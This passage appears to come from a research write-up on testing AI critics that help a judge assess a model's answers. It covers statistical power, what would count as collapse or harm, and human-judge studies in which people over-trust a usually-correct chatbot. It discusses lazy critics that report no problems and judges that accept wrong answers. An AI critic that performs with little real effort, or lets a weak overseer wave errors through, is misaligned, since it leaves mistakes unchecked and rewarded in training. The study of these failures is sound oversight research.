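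*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong answers rejected) − *z*(share of right answers rejected)

where *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so that *d*′ is 1.10. A critic that always agrees raises those shares to 90% and 60%, and *d*′ falls slightly to 1.03. If 70% of the answers are right, accuracy rises from 74% to 75%, although the judge now accepts half as many wrong answers again.

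Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are usually right on the questions in their study, so the judge's accuracy is high even though nobody checks the model's answers. They propose measuring how much higher a model scores when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for a false one. Under OpenTrust that difference is zero, because the judge believes either answer.

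One way to test a critic is to give the judge a correct and an incorrect program for each problem, in separate rounds. The critic is useful for training if it widens the gap between the judge's scores for the two programs. Using the same problem for both programs keeps its difficulty from distorting the comparison, but this requires problems that the proposer solves only some of the time.

### How many tasks the experiment needs

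An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level if the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. Elasky and colleagues had standard errors of about 1.2 and 1.7 points in their gpt-oss and smaller Qwen pairings, each on roughly 950 tasks, so they could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 points or more. The published interval for Opus on only 120 grid puzzles implies a standard error of about 5 points, so an experiment of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

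Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the detectable difference takes four times as many tasks. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 2,700 to 5,400 tasks, and a one-point difference more than 10,000. Sampling the judge several times per answer reduces some of the noise, but not the noise from the choice of problems. Adding several programs for one problem reduces the standard error less than adding the same number of programs for different problems.

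Estimating the retained share takes even more data. In the invented example, the lazy critic with capped search gained 4 points and the full critic gained 12, a retained share of 0.33. If the lazy critic's gain has a standard error of 1.5 points, the true share could be from about 0.1 to 0.6, even if the full critic's gain were known exactly. The experimenter should resample the problems and recalculate the whole fraction each time, because both gains use the same baseline and their errors are therefore correlated.

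Results for wrong answers come from a smaller sample. If 74% of 950 programs are correct, about 250 are wrong. If the judge's verdict differs between two conditions on a fifth of those, the experiment can reliably detect a change in the judge's acceptance rate only if it is at least about 8 percentage points. The experimenter could add more wrong programs, but then the judge would face a proposer that is wrong unusually often, which might affect how much it trusts either speaker.

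With nine conditions, two versions of what the judge knows and several measures, some differences will look significant by chance. A sensible first experiment would use only the assessing critic and compare answer-only judging with three levels of search by that critic (none, capped and full). It would also name the main comparisons in advance.

### Results that would count as collapse or harm

A lazy critic that doesn't differ significantly from the baseline isn't proof of collapse, because the experiment may have been too small. The experimenter has to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, say two points, and show that the confidence interval lies within it. If there is truly no difference, this takes roughly 3,000 to 6,000 tasks. The possible results are then:

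| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Full critic does not clearly beat the baseline | There is no measured advantage to lose, so the test is uninformative |
| Full critic clearly beats the baseline, and the lazy critic is within two points of it | Collapse |
| Lazy critic is clearly above the baseline and clearly below the full critic | Partial dependence |
| Lazy critic is clearly below the baseline | Harm |
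| Full critic clearly beats the baseline, and the lazy critic is within two points of the full critic | The extra search adds little |

If the intervals are too wide to fit any row, the result is inconclusive. A lazy critic that beats the baseline but not the placebo has helped only by being present. A clear rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepts should also count as harm, even if macro-F1 stays the same, because accepting those answers during training would reward mistakes.

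### Human judges

A version of the test with people needs another comparison, because a person can score well by deferring to a proposer that is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot's help did better than both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On the factual questions, people who were right exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot on average, and those who exchanged none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain came from people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and trusting the chatbot when they didn't.

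In the main experiment, 106 people judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They knew the answers were usually but not always correct. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, their judgments were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also had the model's suggestions on what to research. Accepting every answer would have been right 75% of the time.

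The research raised people's confidence in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong, though by less than when they were correct. A common reason was that people had found nothing to contradict the answer. A lazy critic that reports no problems could encourage the same inference. The experimenter should therefore record each person's confidence before the critique, after it, and after the person has checked the answer. The experimenter should also report the score a person would get by always accepting the answer.

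Each judge should see only one kind of critic. A judge who had read several empty critiques would learn to distrust the critic, which would spoil the condition where judges don't know about its effort. Every condition should use the same questions, because questions varied more than people in Recchia and colleagues' statistical model (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29). Adding questions may therefore help more than adding judges.

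By the study's own calculation, 106 people in two groups would give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 percentage points, or four more correct verdicts out of 48. But GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions. If a lazy critic did harm only on those 12, it would have to mislead people on four of them to produce a change that large. A study of the same size could easily miss the effect of a critic that misled people on one or two.
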